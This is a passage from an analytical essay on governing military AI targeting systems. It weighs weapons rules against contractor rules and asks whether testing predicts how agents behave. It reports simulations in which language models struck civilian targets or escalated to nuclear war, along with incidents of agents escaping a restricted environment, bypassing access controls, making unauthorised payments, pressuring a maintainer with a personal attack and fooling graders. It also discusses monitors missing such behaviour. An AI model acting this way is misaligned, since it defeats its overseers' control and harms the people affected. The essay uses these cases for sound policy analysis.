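Weapons rules already require several of these, at least for autonomous weapons. Contractor rules would make the biggest difference to software such as Maven and Agent Network, which probably falls outside the directive.

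Most of the exclusions in the first row are Pentagon policy, which a defence secretary can change. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American advocacy group, wants Congress to require human involvement by law before the military goes further with such systems. A statute would bring the rules for AI closer to those for contractors in interrogation, where Congress set the limit itself.

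Rules based on past conduct are harder to apply to AI. A guard with ten clean years is the same person under a new contract, but a new version of a model may behave quite differently from its predecessor even if it has the same name, so the old record is only a rough guide. The Pentagon's policy of adopting new models within 30 days leaves little time to build a new record. The supplier's record may be more useful. Before renewing a contract, the government can check whether the company reported faults promptly and whether its earlier test results matched performance in use.

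The Montreux Document recommends that people be able to recognise a company's staff, from a distance where possible, and tell them apart from public officials. For an AI agent, identification would matter most to people in headquarters. An officer reading a target list should be able to see which entries an agent produced and from which sources. After a wrongful strike, investigators would need to know which version of the agent was running and who had instructed it.

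The amount of supervision could vary with the task. Annett and Giordano (2025), in *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict*, would give AI more freedom when it sorts intelligence and require immediate human approval when it designates or engages a target. Field supervisors could override the system in real time, and it would archive its outputs and its operators' decisions. Annett and Giordano accept that human approval slows the system down, but they think the delay is worthwhile because they believe only people can assess whether the expected civilian harm is proportionate.

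### What does not carry over

Contractor law also depends on facts about people that have no equivalent in software.

Punishment is the most obvious difference between a contractor and an AI agent. A court can imprison a guard, but Nichols points out that an agent has no career to end and no guilty mind in law. A court can still punish the people around the agent, but that is separate from controlling the agent itself.

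Fear of dismissal matters more from day to day. A guard who needs the salary has a reason to behave even when no supervisor is watching. An operator can shut down an AI agent, but the agent has no income to lose and no family to support.

The conscience of human staff is a further safeguard. An employee may refuse to take part in a crime, or may report a colleague who does, and the Montreux Document encourages states to look for companies that protect whistle-blowers. An AI henchman would do neither. O'Keefe and colleagues add that its memory might be erasable, which would leave investigators with less evidence. Designing AI agents to respect the law is an attempt to replace conscience, but nobody can yet assume that it works.

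The law of war also usually gives contractors civilian status and, in some cases, prisoner-of-war status, and an AI agent can have neither. This difference removes a restraint on the company that supplies the agent. A firm that lets its human staff drift from logistics into targeting exposes them to lawful attack, so it has a reason to refuse the targeting work, whereas a firm whose agent drifts in the same way may risk only some computers.

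### Supervision and removal without punishment

These differences matter less if supervision and removal can work without punishment, and sometimes they can. The US Army describes its mine-detection dogs as a specialised tool, according to Nichols, but it still assigns dog teams missions and tracks their readiness. A handler whose dog starts missing mines can take it off duty without blaming it. Punishment has done little to control even human contractors, because American courts have convicted few of them. Sending a dangerous guard home is also much quicker than a trial.

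Supervision takes time, though. US forces hit about 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of the Iran war, roughly 340 a day. Spending an hour checking each one would have required about 43 people a day working eight-hour shifts. That is more than twice the roughly 20 people in the Army targeting cell that used Maven in exercises, but far fewer than the 2,000 in the equivalent cell in 2003. The Pentagon could staff these checks if it accepted a smaller saving in personnel. The first day would have been harder, because checking more than 1,000 targets would have required at least 125 people. Checking the options an agent had rejected would take longer still, because there might be thousands of them.

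Removal has a different weakness, because commanders may be reluctant to use it. Copies of an agent share their faults, and Nichols warns that they can fail together. Engineers can repair every copy at once, which is an advantage over people, but withdrawing the model also stops them all, perhaps in the middle of a battle. A commander may therefore prefer to keep a doubtful model running, though a headquarters could reduce that pressure by keeping a second model tested and ready. The order to drop Anthropic's models shows that the government can remove a supplier. But the order followed a dispute over contract terms, so it is weak evidence that officials would withdraw a useful model for making mistakes.

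Both controls also need a working connection. Nichols judges a subordinate partly by whether it can carry out the commander's intent when cut off from headquarters, which is when nobody can supervise or recall it. A soldier who is cut off still has a conscience and can expect a court-martial, but an agent has only its training and whatever limits engineers have built into it. Contractor rules could therefore add a good deal for an agent that works inside a headquarters, as Agent Network does, but very little for one that the enemy can isolate by jamming, or for the Zaporizhzhia drone, which had no antenna. After launch, the safety of such a system depends on the checks that people made beforehand, most of which belong to weapons rules.

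## The case for new rules, divided rules or a ban

Weapons rules suit a drone that nobody can recall, and contractor rules suit an AI agent at headquarters, but both leave gaps. Governments could fill the gaps by writing new law, or by applying one set of rules to the system and the other to its supplier. They could also ban AI from targeting.

### Weapons, soldiers, children and dogs

In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and the Limits of Analogy* (2018), the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof compared autonomous weapons with ordinary weapons, combatants, child soldiers and animals used in war. She found that lawyers who rely on any of these comparisons get at least one legally important trait wrong.

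Comparing an autonomous system to a weapon or to a combatant can settle whether it is lawful before anyone looks at the facts. It passes as a weapon because an army can use it lawfully where there are no civilians, but it would have failed as a combatant in 2018 because it could not reliably tell a fighter from a civilian by itself. Crootof noticed that people on both sides of the debate over a ban switch comparisons when it suits them, and admits to having done so too. Campaigners for a ban describe killer robots that cannot obey the law, then cite the ban on blinding lasers to show that states can ban such weapons. Opponents say the systems are ordinary weapons, then praise them for never getting tired or vengeful.

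Lawyers who treat the system as a weapon underestimate its independence. A weapons review makes sense only if soldiers use the same weapon that engineers tested, and a system that learns in the field may gradually become a different one. Crootof mentions remedies including short deployments, regular checks and resets, and a ban on field learning that affects the choice of targets. All of them would probably need new national guidelines, if not international ones.

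Treating the system as a combatant overstates its independence. Armies get soldiers to follow the law through training, which relies on the common sense and basic morality they already have, and through the threat of punishment, which relies on their fear of prison. Soldiers also keep some freedom to choose even under threat, whereas an operator can switch an autonomous weapon to a mode that needs human approval for each attack, and an enemy who hacks it can take it over completely.

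Child soldiers seem a closer comparison, since they act on their own and the youngest probably cannot form the intent that a war crime requires. But states ban the use of child soldiers to protect the children, a reason that does not apply to drones. Under that ban, a commander who uses children is already committing a war crime, so there is always someone to prosecute. No such ban covers autonomous weapons, and Crootof thought one unlikely.

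She considers animals the best comparison. In the Second World War the Soviet army trained dogs to carry explosives under German tanks, but it used its own diesel tanks for the training. In battle the dogs looked for the familiar smell and ran towards Soviet tanks. An engineer today would call this a problem with the training data. Handlers deal with an animal's unpredictability by training it thoroughly and using it only for certain jobs, and the same approach is sensible for AI. But there is almost no law on the military use of animals. The treaties on armed conflict mention animals only once, in a ban on booby-traps attached to them or their carcasses.

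All four comparisons also encourage lawyers to picture military AI as a single entity. Crootof imagined a network of sensors, uncrewed vehicles and central "brains" in which no component is an autonomous weapon, but which together allow a new way of fighting. Maven is already fairly close to such a network.

Crootof would keep the existing law, which she thinks can handle most of the systems in use when she wrote, and add to it. She wants standards for reviewing and training more independent systems, accountability for accidents that no individual could foresee (through "war torts", under which states would pay), and a wider discussion of how much human oversight any attack needs. In *Weapon, Combatant, Child, Animal*, a synopsis of the argument in Just Security, she suggests a "Convention on Certain Unconventional Warfighters". States would negotiate it outside the Convention on Certain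 Conventional Weapons, because talks about conventional weapons lead delegates to think of AI as another conventional weapon.

### Whether the contractor comparison survives

Most of what Crootof says about combatants also applies to hired guards, although contractors are not among the four comparisons. Unlike an AI agent, a guard has agreed to the contract and can resign. Contractor rules also deal with people whom a supervisor can count and name. An agent may start a dozen others that run for a few minutes and disappear, so an order to remove the one that misbehaved may come after it is gone.

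These objections do not apply to Palantir as a company. A firm that sells services to an army is a contractor almost by definition. Palantir is a legal person that can have duties, pay damages and lose contracts, and its engineers can receive training and go to prison.

Officers can also still supervise an agent and remove it, because neither requires the agent to be a person. So Crootof's argument is a good reason not to call an agent a contractor, but it doesn't count against supervising one.

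### General rules or new ones

Charles Dunlap, a law professor and retired US Air Force general, thinks the best way to regulate any weapon is to insist on strict obedience to the existing law of war, instead of writing special rules for each invention. General rules have the advantage of not going out of date. Crootof's definition of an autonomous weapon shows the risk of being specific. It covers only systems that select and attack targets independently, so a treaty that used it would have left out Maven and Agent Network.

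Campaigners can answer that states should draft broader rules. Privacy International's *When algorithms go to war*, a report written with the peace organisation PAX, argues for binding international rules on all military AI, including decision-support systems, and for corporate accountability.

General rules also leave officials without answers to practical questions. In *The military use of AI and the law of armed conflict*, Sari and Evans (2026) agree with Dunlap that the existing law applies to AI in full, but they find a great deal of uncertainty about what it requires. For example, a commander must do everything feasible to verify a target, but it is unclear what that means when even the engineers cannot explain why the software chose the target. The law and ethics section of Britain's main policy document on dependable military AI has almost 50 paragraphs on ethics and three on law.

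A bigger problem for supporters of a treaty is that they may never get one. At the November 2026 conference in Geneva, seven countries proposed negotiations on autonomous weapons. Løvold (2026) works for a group that wanted a treaty, but gives a detailed account of the last night's drafting in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. At about two in the morning, the draft still committed states to "negotiate" an instrument that would include "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and they were gone by half past three. States will instead "elaborate" an instrument by consensus, which gives each of them a veto. They have until 2028, according to the Associated Press, and NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) adds that the rules they suggest could be optional.

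Future of Life Institute's *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026) is subtitled "We must take the issue elsewhere". Crootof had asked for another forum years earlier, but her reason was that the focus on weapons was misleading. Moving the talks would solve that problem and remove the veto, but it would not make Russia or the United States join.

Much of the list does not need a treaty, though. A government acting alone could limit learning in the field, promise compensation for accidents and set standards for reviewing systems that change. These rules would bind only its own forces.

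### Weapons rules for the system, contractor rules for the company

Crootof accepts that the best comparison can vary with the question. A self-driving truck is a vehicle when a court applies the speed limit, but it may be more like a driver or an employee when the court decides who pays for a crash. Military AI could be treated the same way, with reviewers applying weapons rules to the software and officials applying contractor rules to the firm that supplies it.

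Armies have long relied on technology firms. During the Vietnam War, IBM reportedly posted 250 employees to Southeast Asia to install and maintain data-processing equipment for the American military. To examine what has changed since then, Mouratidi's *Outsourcing Military AI to Private Tech Companies* compares today's AI companies with private military and security companies (PMSCs) and with conventional arms makers. It finds that the AI companies partly resemble both.

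Like PMSCs, AI companies have no treaty of their own, and voluntary codes fill some of the gap. But a PMSC's guards may use force themselves, while an AI company's engineers choose the data, software design and screens that shape what officers see of the battlefield. It is also harder to tell when those engineers are taking part in the fighting. The Tallinn Manual 2.0, an academic study of the law on cyber operations, reports that its experts could not agree whether someone who supplies malware for attacks without knowing the exact target is participating directly in hostilities. Mouratidi thinks the argument for direct participation is plausible only for "forward deployed engineers", whom companies send to work alongside troops.

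Like employees of arms makers, employees of AI companies usually do not participate in hostilities, but their workplaces may become military objectives. Iran attacked data centres of Amazon's cloud business this year, apparently because the business had a role in American and Israeli targeting. Governments control arms makers largely through export licences, which work less well for AI because an algorithm, its training data and the finished model may come from several countries and have mostly civilian uses.

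Mouratidi identifies two differences that matter most. The first is how much depends on design decisions that engineers make in advance. Someone at the company chooses and cleans the data that teaches a model to recognize military vehicles, perhaps years before an officer relies on its answer. The second is continual updating. Even a "frozen" model, which does not learn in use, gets worse as the war changes, so people have to monitor it, collect users' feedback and retrain it. Some governments would like to take over this work after the sale but say they lack the expertise, so buying a model resembles buying a service.

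Neither Mouratidi nor Sari and Evans explicitly propose the division, but each difference fits one half of it reasonably well. If Palantir changed how Maven ranks targets, military lawyers and testers would decide whether officers could use the new version, and for which targets. Contracting officials would check whether Palantir had announced the change, trained its engineers in the law of war and reported earlier faults. Sari and Evans think that even the suppliers of Maven's language models may count as PMSCs under a broad reading of the Montreux Document.

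Both halves may start too late, however. States have a duty to review weapons, but a company that develops one with private money does not. International law also doesn't generally stop the company from building a system that no army could use lawfully. Sari and Evans show that in Britain, the defence ministry traditionally holds its first legal review when it commits money to develop a weapon, but start-ups now build products with investors' money and offer them more or less finished. Sari and Evans quote the American firm Anduril as saying "we don’t wait for our customers to tell us what they need".

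If lawyers find a serious fault at that stage, the ministry has to pay for a redesign, restrict the product's use or give it up. Sari and Evans expect that some officials would prefer to bend the law. They want the ministry to work out what the law requires for each kind of use, turn this into performance requirements and publish them before companies start designing. Small firms rarely employ anyone who knows the law of war. The ministry's weapons reviewers know it but have no mandate to advise businesses that are new to defence. Giving them that mandate, and more staff, would cost little compared with redesigning a drone.

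Frequent updates make divided rules hard to apply, because a single update can fall under both the contractor rules and the weapons rules. Suppose an engineer at the supplier edits a language model's standing instructions, and the model starts classifying more buildings as possible command posts. The engineer has carried out the contract and also changed a targeting system. The contracting officer may assume that the weapons lawyers know about the change when nobody has told them.

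The contract can prevent this if it requires the supplier to announce every change and keep it switched off until a reviewer has cleared it or judged it too small to matter. It can also give reviewers access to the data and test results they need. Contractor rules would then provide the information that weapons rules depend on. That seems to me a better reason to combine them than any resemblance between Palantir and a guard company. But this works only if the government can insist on such terms, and Mouratidi doubts that governments still negotiate with the largest technology firms as equals.

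### Companies that make rules

Mouratidi therefore turns to a third model, social media companies. Scholars call them the "new governors" of speech because they decide what billions of people may post. Meta, which owns Facebook, set up a court-like Oversight Board to rule on disputed posts.

An AI supplier may gain similar influence over the law of war. If its software marks a building as a target at 80 per cent confidence, and officers in several armies use that setting for years, 80 per cent may come to look like the legal standard for a reasonable check, although no government chose it. Mouratidi warns that corporate practice can become the accepted meaning of compliance in this way.

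She offers the comparison as a direction for research and does not derive rules from it. One obvious weakness is that people whose posts Facebook deletes usually find out and can appeal, whereas a family whose house an army has bombed will probably never learn which software setting made the house a target. An oversight board for targeting software would need access to classified records and someone to bring cases on behalf of the dead. A more modest lesson from social media is that governments should know which thresholds their suppliers have chosen and set the important ones themselves.

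### Keeping AI out of targeting

All these proposals assume that armed forces will go on using AI to find targets. Amnesty International's *Joint Statement on Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Warfare* (2026), which other organisations and individuals also signed, calls on states to stop using any AI tools in military targeting, including language models and software that only recommends targets. It also calls on states to stop exporting such systems and to disclose how they use AI in war. It asks companies to refuse contracts with forces that may be violating international law.

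The June statement goes further than most calls for a ban. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that attack people, and Cummings wants to keep generative AI from controlling or guiding weapons. The statement would also cover Maven, even when a person approves every strike.

The signatories' main argument is that when software produces targets so quickly, officers do not and perhaps cannot properly distinguish civilians, weigh the expected harm or take precautions. Opaque software also makes it hard to find out who was responsible for an error. The signatories reject the usual answer of keeping a "human in the loop", along with guardrails built into the model, because they expect the human's approval to become a rubber stamp. Israeli officers reportedly spent 20 seconds on each of Lavender's suggestions, which is good evidence for this worry, though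 it comes from one army in one war.

A halt could also lead to more civilian deaths. People bombed the wrong buildings long before AI, and Mouratidi reports a view that AI could improve compliance so much that refusing to use it would be irresponsible. Sari and Evans argue that the lawfulness of an attack depends on how well the checks are done, not on the machine's share of the work as such. They also doubt that anyone can draw a firm line between software that supports a commander's judgement and software that replaces it.

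Greater accuracy may not be enough to protect civilians, however, if the number of strikes rises faster. Suppose a headquarters plans 100 strikes a day without AI and gets 4 per cent of them wrong, but with AI plans 1,000 and gets 2 per cent wrong. The error rate halves, but wrong strikes rise from 4 a day to 20. Unless the faster campaign also ends much sooner, civilians are worse off. The tenfold increase is realistic, since CSIS gives the same ratio for the first day of the Iran war, but nobody has published the error rates needed to tell whether AI has this effect in practice.

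This reasoning supports a limit on pace better than a complete halt. For instance, a government could cap the number of targets each officer approves in a shift. A halt would also remove tools that protect civilians. Read literally, the statement covers software that searches a target list for schools and outdated records. Such software might have saved the children in Minab. However, the signatories may accept exceptions later, since they say that technical fixes cannot work "at present" and would allow exports of AI for non-lethal military decisions once real human control and accountability were possible.

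Individual companies are unlikely to bring about a halt by refusing military work. In April 2026, more than 560 Google employees asked their chief executive to keep the company's AI out of classified military work. Even if Google had agreed, the Pentagon could have used other suppliers, and Grok is already used in Maven. Only governments can stop their own forces from using AI, and the American government is moving in the other direction.

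The Berkman Klein Center's *Symposium on PMSCs* (2025) summarises Asaf Lubin's narrower question of whether governments should outsource some sovereign functions at all. A ban on outsourcing would remove the company but keep the AI, much as Congress removed contractors from interrogation. If a government did the same for targeting, it would have to build and run its own models, and the companies employ most of the people who know how. It would be easier to let companies build the software but allow only military staff to set its thresholds or change it during a war. The armed forces would first need to train those staff, which would take longer than signing another contract.

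## Can testing before deployment predict how an AI agent will behave?

Under weapons rules, a reviewer approves an AI agent for a task by relying on tests to predict what it will do once officers use it. If tests can't predict that, the approval is worth little, and armed forces have to supervise the agent closely, as they would a contractor. The case for contractor rules rests largely on the claim that testing doesn't work well enough. Most of the evidence comes from simulations and civilian software, and it supports each side on different points.

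### Illustration: 300 tests without a failure

Suppose testers show a planning agent 300 different situations in which it should leave a protected building off a target list, and it does so every time. The agent may still have a fault. If it failed in 1 per cent of such situations, it would have about a 5 per cent chance of passing all 300 tests (0.99 to the power of 300 is about 0.05), and a higher failure rate would make a perfect score even less likely. Statisticians therefore put the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate at about 1 per cent. The agent might fail up to about 100 times in 10,000 similar uses, and at the average pace of the US strikes on Iran, 10,000 targets take about a month.

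To lower the bound to 1 failure in 10,000 uses, testers would need about 30,000 tests without a failure. This is easier with software than with missiles, because a computer can run the tests overnight without destroying anything. But somebody has to write realistic situations and work out the right answer to each.

The calculation also assumes that the tests are independent and similar to actual use. If the 300 tests are one scenario with 300 different street names, they provide little more evidence than a single test. And if every test supplies an up-to-date building record, a perfect score doesn't show how the agent handles an outdated one, like the record of the school in Minab.

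### Why agents are harder to test than older software

Programmers of older battlefield software had to list in advance what the system should look for, such as an object crossing a perimeter, and testers could check each item on that list. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (Davidovic, 2026) describes how agents built on language models differ. A commander can tell such an agent in plain language that one of several trucks may be carrying a hostage, and ask it to find out which. The agent breaks the job into smaller tasks, directs sensors to collect more data, reconciles conflicting reports, and decides when it has enough evidence or needs to ask a person. It also keeps a memory of what worked before.

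Davidovic, a researcher at the Peace Research Institute Oslo, argues that this shifts initiative and interpretation from people to the agent, so human judgement has little effect on that part of the process. For example, an officer who approves the final answer has not chosen which sensors to trust. Davidovic concludes that, for the foreseeable future, armed forces cannot justify using such agents to combine data or manage battles in lethal operations, but considers a ban unrealistic.

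This argument is conceptual, with no experimental support, and commanders have always left much of the interpretation to junior analysts. But it helps explain why agents are harder to test. When an agent chooses its own data, testers cannot fix its inputs in advance. Because it has memory, it may also change after testing, a problem Crootof raised about systems that learn in the field.

### Civilian targets in simulated air wars

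In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) ran 90 simulated air wars to measure how often language models choose targets that the law protects. Each war had six fictional nations, all run by the same model, and lasted 14 turns. On each turn a nation could take three actions from a list of 30, ranging from diplomatic messages to air strikes. Five of the listed actions were strikes on civilian targets: a commercial airport, a refugee camp, a religious gathering, a hospital and a residential city. Another five were strikes on dual-use targets, such as railway stations and power facilities, which serve both civilians and armed forces and are lawful to attack only in some circumstances.

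Drinkall tested three general-purpose models, none of them adapted for military use, in 30 simulated wars each. The wars were split evenly between the South China Sea, Eastern Europe and the Middle East.

| Model | Wars with at least one strike on a civilian target | Average strikes on civilian targets per war | Average strikes on dual-use targets per war |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1 (Meta) | 67% | 3.47 | 17.43 |
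| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | about 33% | 1.50 | 16.83 |
| Gemini-2.5 (Google) | 17% | 0.90 | 14.77 |

LLaMA-3.1 was significantly more likely than the other two models to choose at least one civilian target, and the region made no significant difference. This supports weapons rules, because testers could have rejected LLaMA-3.1 on this evidence in any of the three regions.

The dual-use strikes are harder to interpret. The three models chose them about equally often, but Gemini-2.5 chose nearly twice as many in the Middle East as in the South China Sea. A count cannot show how many of these strikes were unlawful, because that depends on how the enemy was using each railway station at the time. Such tests therefore work better for clear prohibitions, such as the ban on bombing hospitals, than for judgements about proportionality.

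The civilian strikes also came in clusters. Gemini-2.5 averaged 0.90 per war, or 27 in total, all in five of its 30 wars. LLaMA-3.1 made about 104 in 20 wars. For both models, wars with any civilian strikes averaged about five. Perhaps copies of a model tend to fail together, or perhaps the nations were retaliating against one another. Either way, a tester who ran only ten wars with Gemini-2.5 would have had about one chance in six of seeing no civilian strikes.

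Short tests would also have missed the increase in harm in later turns. Drinkall gave each type of civilian or dual-use strike a harm score based on deaths in three real attacks of that type. The average score rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. An agent that will run for days in a headquarters therefore needs to be tested for days.

Drinkall acknowledges that the setup may have encouraged aggression because half of the listed actions were strikes. The study also had no human comparison, so it is unclear whether officers playing the same game would have done better.

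### Restraint that ended with a deadline

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. They played 21 games against each other and against copies of themselves. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced its intended action and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Twelve of the games had a stated deadline.

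GPT-5.2 was so cautious without a deadline that it lost all four of its games against the other models, but it won six out of eight games with a deadline. Payne scored the actions on a scale where 125 is a nuclear threat, 450 is the use of tactical nuclear weapons and 1,000 is all-out nuclear war. The median of GPT-5.2's highest scores rose from 175 in games without a deadline to 900 in games with one.

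A tester who had run only the open-ended games might have approved GPT-5.2 as a restrained adviser. Gemini made a similar mistake in two of the games with deadlines. Its written reasoning cited GPT-5.2's habit of not carrying out its threats, just before GPT-5.2 escalated drastically.

 

Both of those games ended in all-out nuclear war, but GPT-5.2 had not chosen it. To imitate accidents, one of Payne's rules occasionally replaced a model's action with a more extreme one, and in both games it raised GPT-5.2's choice from a lesser nuclear step to the highest one. Gemini was the only model that deliberately chose all-out war.

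This kind of misjudgement is a problem for contractor rules too. Checks on past conduct are useful only if a good record predicts good behaviour, but GPT-5.2's record of restraint predicted very little about its behaviour once the deadline approached.

Twenty-one games are too few for firm conclusions. The scenarios with deadlines also differed from the others in other ways, so Payne could not fully separate the effect of time pressure from those differences. If the effect is real, testers can check for it by running every scenario with and without a deadline. They know to do this because Payne identified the possible effect, but they cannot plan tests for conditions nobody has thought of yet.

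### Teams of agents

The Pentagon's Agent Network is a set of agents, so tests on a single agent may not be enough to predict its behavior. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) compared single agents with teams on the same tasks, using five of Anthropic's Claude models. In the main experiments, each team had one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model.

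One task was to build software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions were to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost below about $1,000 per patient, though no software could do both. Of the 100 patients in the test set, 28 had sepsis. Treating 27 of them at $4,000 each and discharging everyone else at $500 would cost an average of $1,445 per patient, so the agents had to decide how far to put safety before cost.

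Software built by teams of agents caught a much smaller share of sepsis cases than software built by single agents, at least with the more capable models. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share was 59 percentage points lower. The gap was about 35 points for two other recent models, but only 1 and 5 points for the two weakest.

The order of the models changed on a second task, a news recommender that had to balance page views against misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17. So a test on one agent did not predict how a team of the same agents would behave, and a team's result on one task did not predict its result on another.

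In the sepsis task, the gap seems to have arisen mainly because no agent took responsibility for the whole job. Agents in teams were less likely to run the finished software on real data, to notice that it missed patients, or to fix the problem once they noticed it. These three differences statistically accounted for 84 per cent of the gap, but they explained the recommender results less well.

Having the agents review each other's work did not reliably help. The best remedy was to give the team a written safety specification and make one agent responsible for the safety of the whole system, with authority to change any other agent's work. That brought most teams close to the level of a single agent.

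Srinivasan and colleagues studied only Claude models and civilian tasks, and they chose conflicting goals. Military staff also often face conflicting goals, such as when a commander wants 1,000 targets by morning and a careful check of each. A reviewer who approves a planning system would therefore need to test the whole team of agents in the arrangement officers will use, and test it again if someone adds agents or changes their roles.

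### Agents that exceeded their instructions

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) reports that staff trying out a model for long tasks inside the company saw new kinds of failure that tests before deployment had not captured. In one case, the model had orders to post its results only to Slack, the company's internal messaging service, but the task's instructions said to post them publicly on GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a way out of its restricted environment and then posted the results publicly.

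A military agent could face the same kind of conflict if a commander's order contradicted a procedure in a planning manual. Checking each action separately may not reveal the problem, because, as OpenAI warns, each step can look acceptable even when nobody would have approved the outcome. OpenAI paused access to the model, wrote new tests based on the failures, and began monitoring whole sequences of actions before restoring limited access.

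OpenAI researcher Hannah Sheahan argued in January that some failures appear only once a model is exposed to the full range of real use. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) proposes finding them by having another model analyse how users respond. This would help less in targeting. An officer can object to a bad suggestion but will not know to object if the agent leaves out an option, and the analysis would miss people who live near a target because they are not users.

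By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of agents doing things that nobody had authorised. Most dated from May or June, and *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company did not discover or disclose them until months later. One agent downloaded 24 years of hospital-bed data from a government website after getting around the controls that had blocked it. Another made a payment from a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it. In both cases the model's written reasoning included the question of whether the action was ethical, and the model took the action anyway.

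The payment happened during a test on 26 June, and OpenAI found out in September. So a test can produce the failure that testers need to know about without anyone noticing. Part of the reason is that companies use AI models to grade other models. The grader in the hospital case did not consistently flag the behaviour and marked some of the agent's answers correct. In October, another grader tried to upload fraudulent reports about an evaluation. Forlini also cites the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who argues that a scoring program that overlooks cheating rewards it, which makes cheating more likely next time.

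Developers other than OpenAI have this problem too. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* covers 44 cases, 21 of them from Anthropic's published reports on its models, and leaves out tests designed to provoke bad behaviour. Anthropic (2026) describes an agent that offered code to matplotlib, a software library for drawing charts. When a maintainer rejected the code, the agent published a personal attack on the maintainer to pressure them into changing their mind.

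These cases don't give a failure rate, since nobody has published how many tasks agents completed without trouble. But they show that developers with large testing teams and full access to their own models failed to predict some of what those models did. The Pentagon has fewer testers and less access to the models.

The same record should worry supporters of contractor rules, because a supervisor who learns of a violation three months later has provided little supervision. OpenAI's developer guide, *Misalignment monitoring*, warns that the company's automatic monitor can miss problems and tells developers to keep human approval for consequential actions. Reading a model's reasoning is also becoming less useful. Fortune (2026) reported in September that OpenAI had found a substantial decline in how much its Astra model's written reasoning can reveal about misbehaviour. In December the UK AI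 Security Institute, a government research body, reported that the most advanced AI systems are becoming harder to monitor.

### How far the evidence carries over to war

The simulation rates, such as the 67 per cent of LLaMA-3.1 simulations that included an attack on civilians, are not forecasts for real campaigns. Drinkall and Payne let the models order attacks directly, whereas Maven and Agent Network offer options that a person can reject. The models were off-the-shelf versions that newer ones have since replaced, and a supplier may train a military version differently. A capable model may recognise a fictional war as a test and behave differently in a real one.

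Simulations predict what kinds of failure will occur in deployment better than they predict how often. If a model picks a hospital as a target in a simulation, we know it can make that error, but a model that never does so in testing might still do so in deployment. Simulations are therefore more useful for rejecting a model than for approving one. Payne makes no stronger claim for the nuclear games, and writes that no one proposes to let language models make nuclear decisions.

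OpenAI's cases have the advantage of being unscripted. The agents had real tools and ordinary tasks, and some tried to get around a restriction. An agent on a closed military network could not reach a public website, but it could still misuse what is on the network. For example, it might get around access controls and choose a target based on intelligence that analysts had withdrawn as unreliable.

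In war, an enemy will also try to fool the agent, as patients do not with a sepsis classifier. An opposing army will set out decoys, forge radio traffic and study how the agent reacts. Peacetime tests can include a team that plays the enemy, but a real enemy has more time and a stronger motive to find a trick that works. Failure rates in combat could therefore well be higher than in any of these studies.

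### Illustration: 1,000 contractors and 1,000 copies

Suppose 1,000 contractors each check one target record a day, and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of making a mistake. About 10 will err on a typical day. The number will vary, but it will rarely exceed 20.

Now suppose 1,000 identical copies of an agent do the same work, and each copy also has a 1 per cent chance of making a mistake each day. If the mistakes all come from one shared fault, such as misreading a new date format in the database, the copies may all err on the same day. In the extreme case, all 1,000 err on one day in every 100, and none err on the other 99. The average is still 10 mistakes a day. A headquarters can plan for 10 mistakes a day, but 1,000 wrong targets in one day could be a catastrophe.

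Real systems fall between these extremes. Copies of a language model can answer the same question differently because they choose words partly at random, and they usually work on different data. People are not fully independent either. Everyone who relied on the same faulty map of Belgrade in 1999 was likely to make the same mistake.

An episode that became public in September suggests how large a shared failure can become. Researchers found that OpenAI's agents had left roughly 17,000 posts on a German wiki for software developers, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). The wiki had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. The agents' mistakes were clearly not independent, but later agents may have found the earlier posts and joined in, so the episode doesn't prove that each agent had the same fault from the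 start.

Shared faults also make testing more worthwhile, because a fault that testers find in one copy is probably in all the others, whereas vetting one guard reveals little about the next.

A second copy of the same model is a poor check on an agent's work because it has the same faults and may overlook the same things. A headquarters would do better to use a person or a different supplier's model. It could also stagger updates across units so that a fault in a new version would not affect all of them at once.

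### Approving versions and supervising use

Because copies of an agent are identical, it makes sense to approve agents by type and version, as weapons reviewers do with missiles, rather than copy by copy. Changes such as new instructions or data would already call for a new review. Reviewers should also treat a change in the memory settings or in the number of agents that work together as a new version. A change of model alone can matter a lot. In Drinkall's results, replacing Gemini-2.5 with LLaMA-3.1 made a war about four times as likely to include a strike on a civilian target.

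Testing before deployment predicts an agent's behavior less well when its task is open-ended, which is a reason to supervise such agents in use. An agent that only labels vehicles in drone video has a narrow task, so testers can assemble tens of thousands of varied images with known answers, and the results should predict its performance fairly well as long as the enemy's vehicles and camouflage stay similar. If an officer asks an agent to find whatever threatens tomorrow's flights, testers have no such set of answers. They can find some faults before deployment, but others will depend on deadlines, conflicting instructions or combinations of data that they did not think to test.

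The choice between testing and supervision therefore depends more on how open-ended the task is than on whether the system carries explosives. Licensing schemes that tie permission to a task already partly reflect this.

Armed forces could also test agents under conditions closer to actual use. A headquarters could run an agent alongside its human targeting staff for several weeks without acting on the agent's output, then compare the agent's target list with the staff's. Officers would see how the agent handles real data and deadlines before anyone relied on it. They could then give it a few tasks under close supervision, much as OpenAI restored access to its model in stages. Supervisors would need to review whole sequences of actions and a sample of the options the agent rejected, and turn every failure they found into a new test.

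This approach would be hard to fit into the Pentagon's 30-day limit for adopting new models, and it offers little help with a drone that will fly beyond radio contact. The safest course is to give such a drone a task narrow enough to test thoroughly, and to give open-ended instructions only to agents that someone can still stop.

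## When is the state responsible for what an AI system does?

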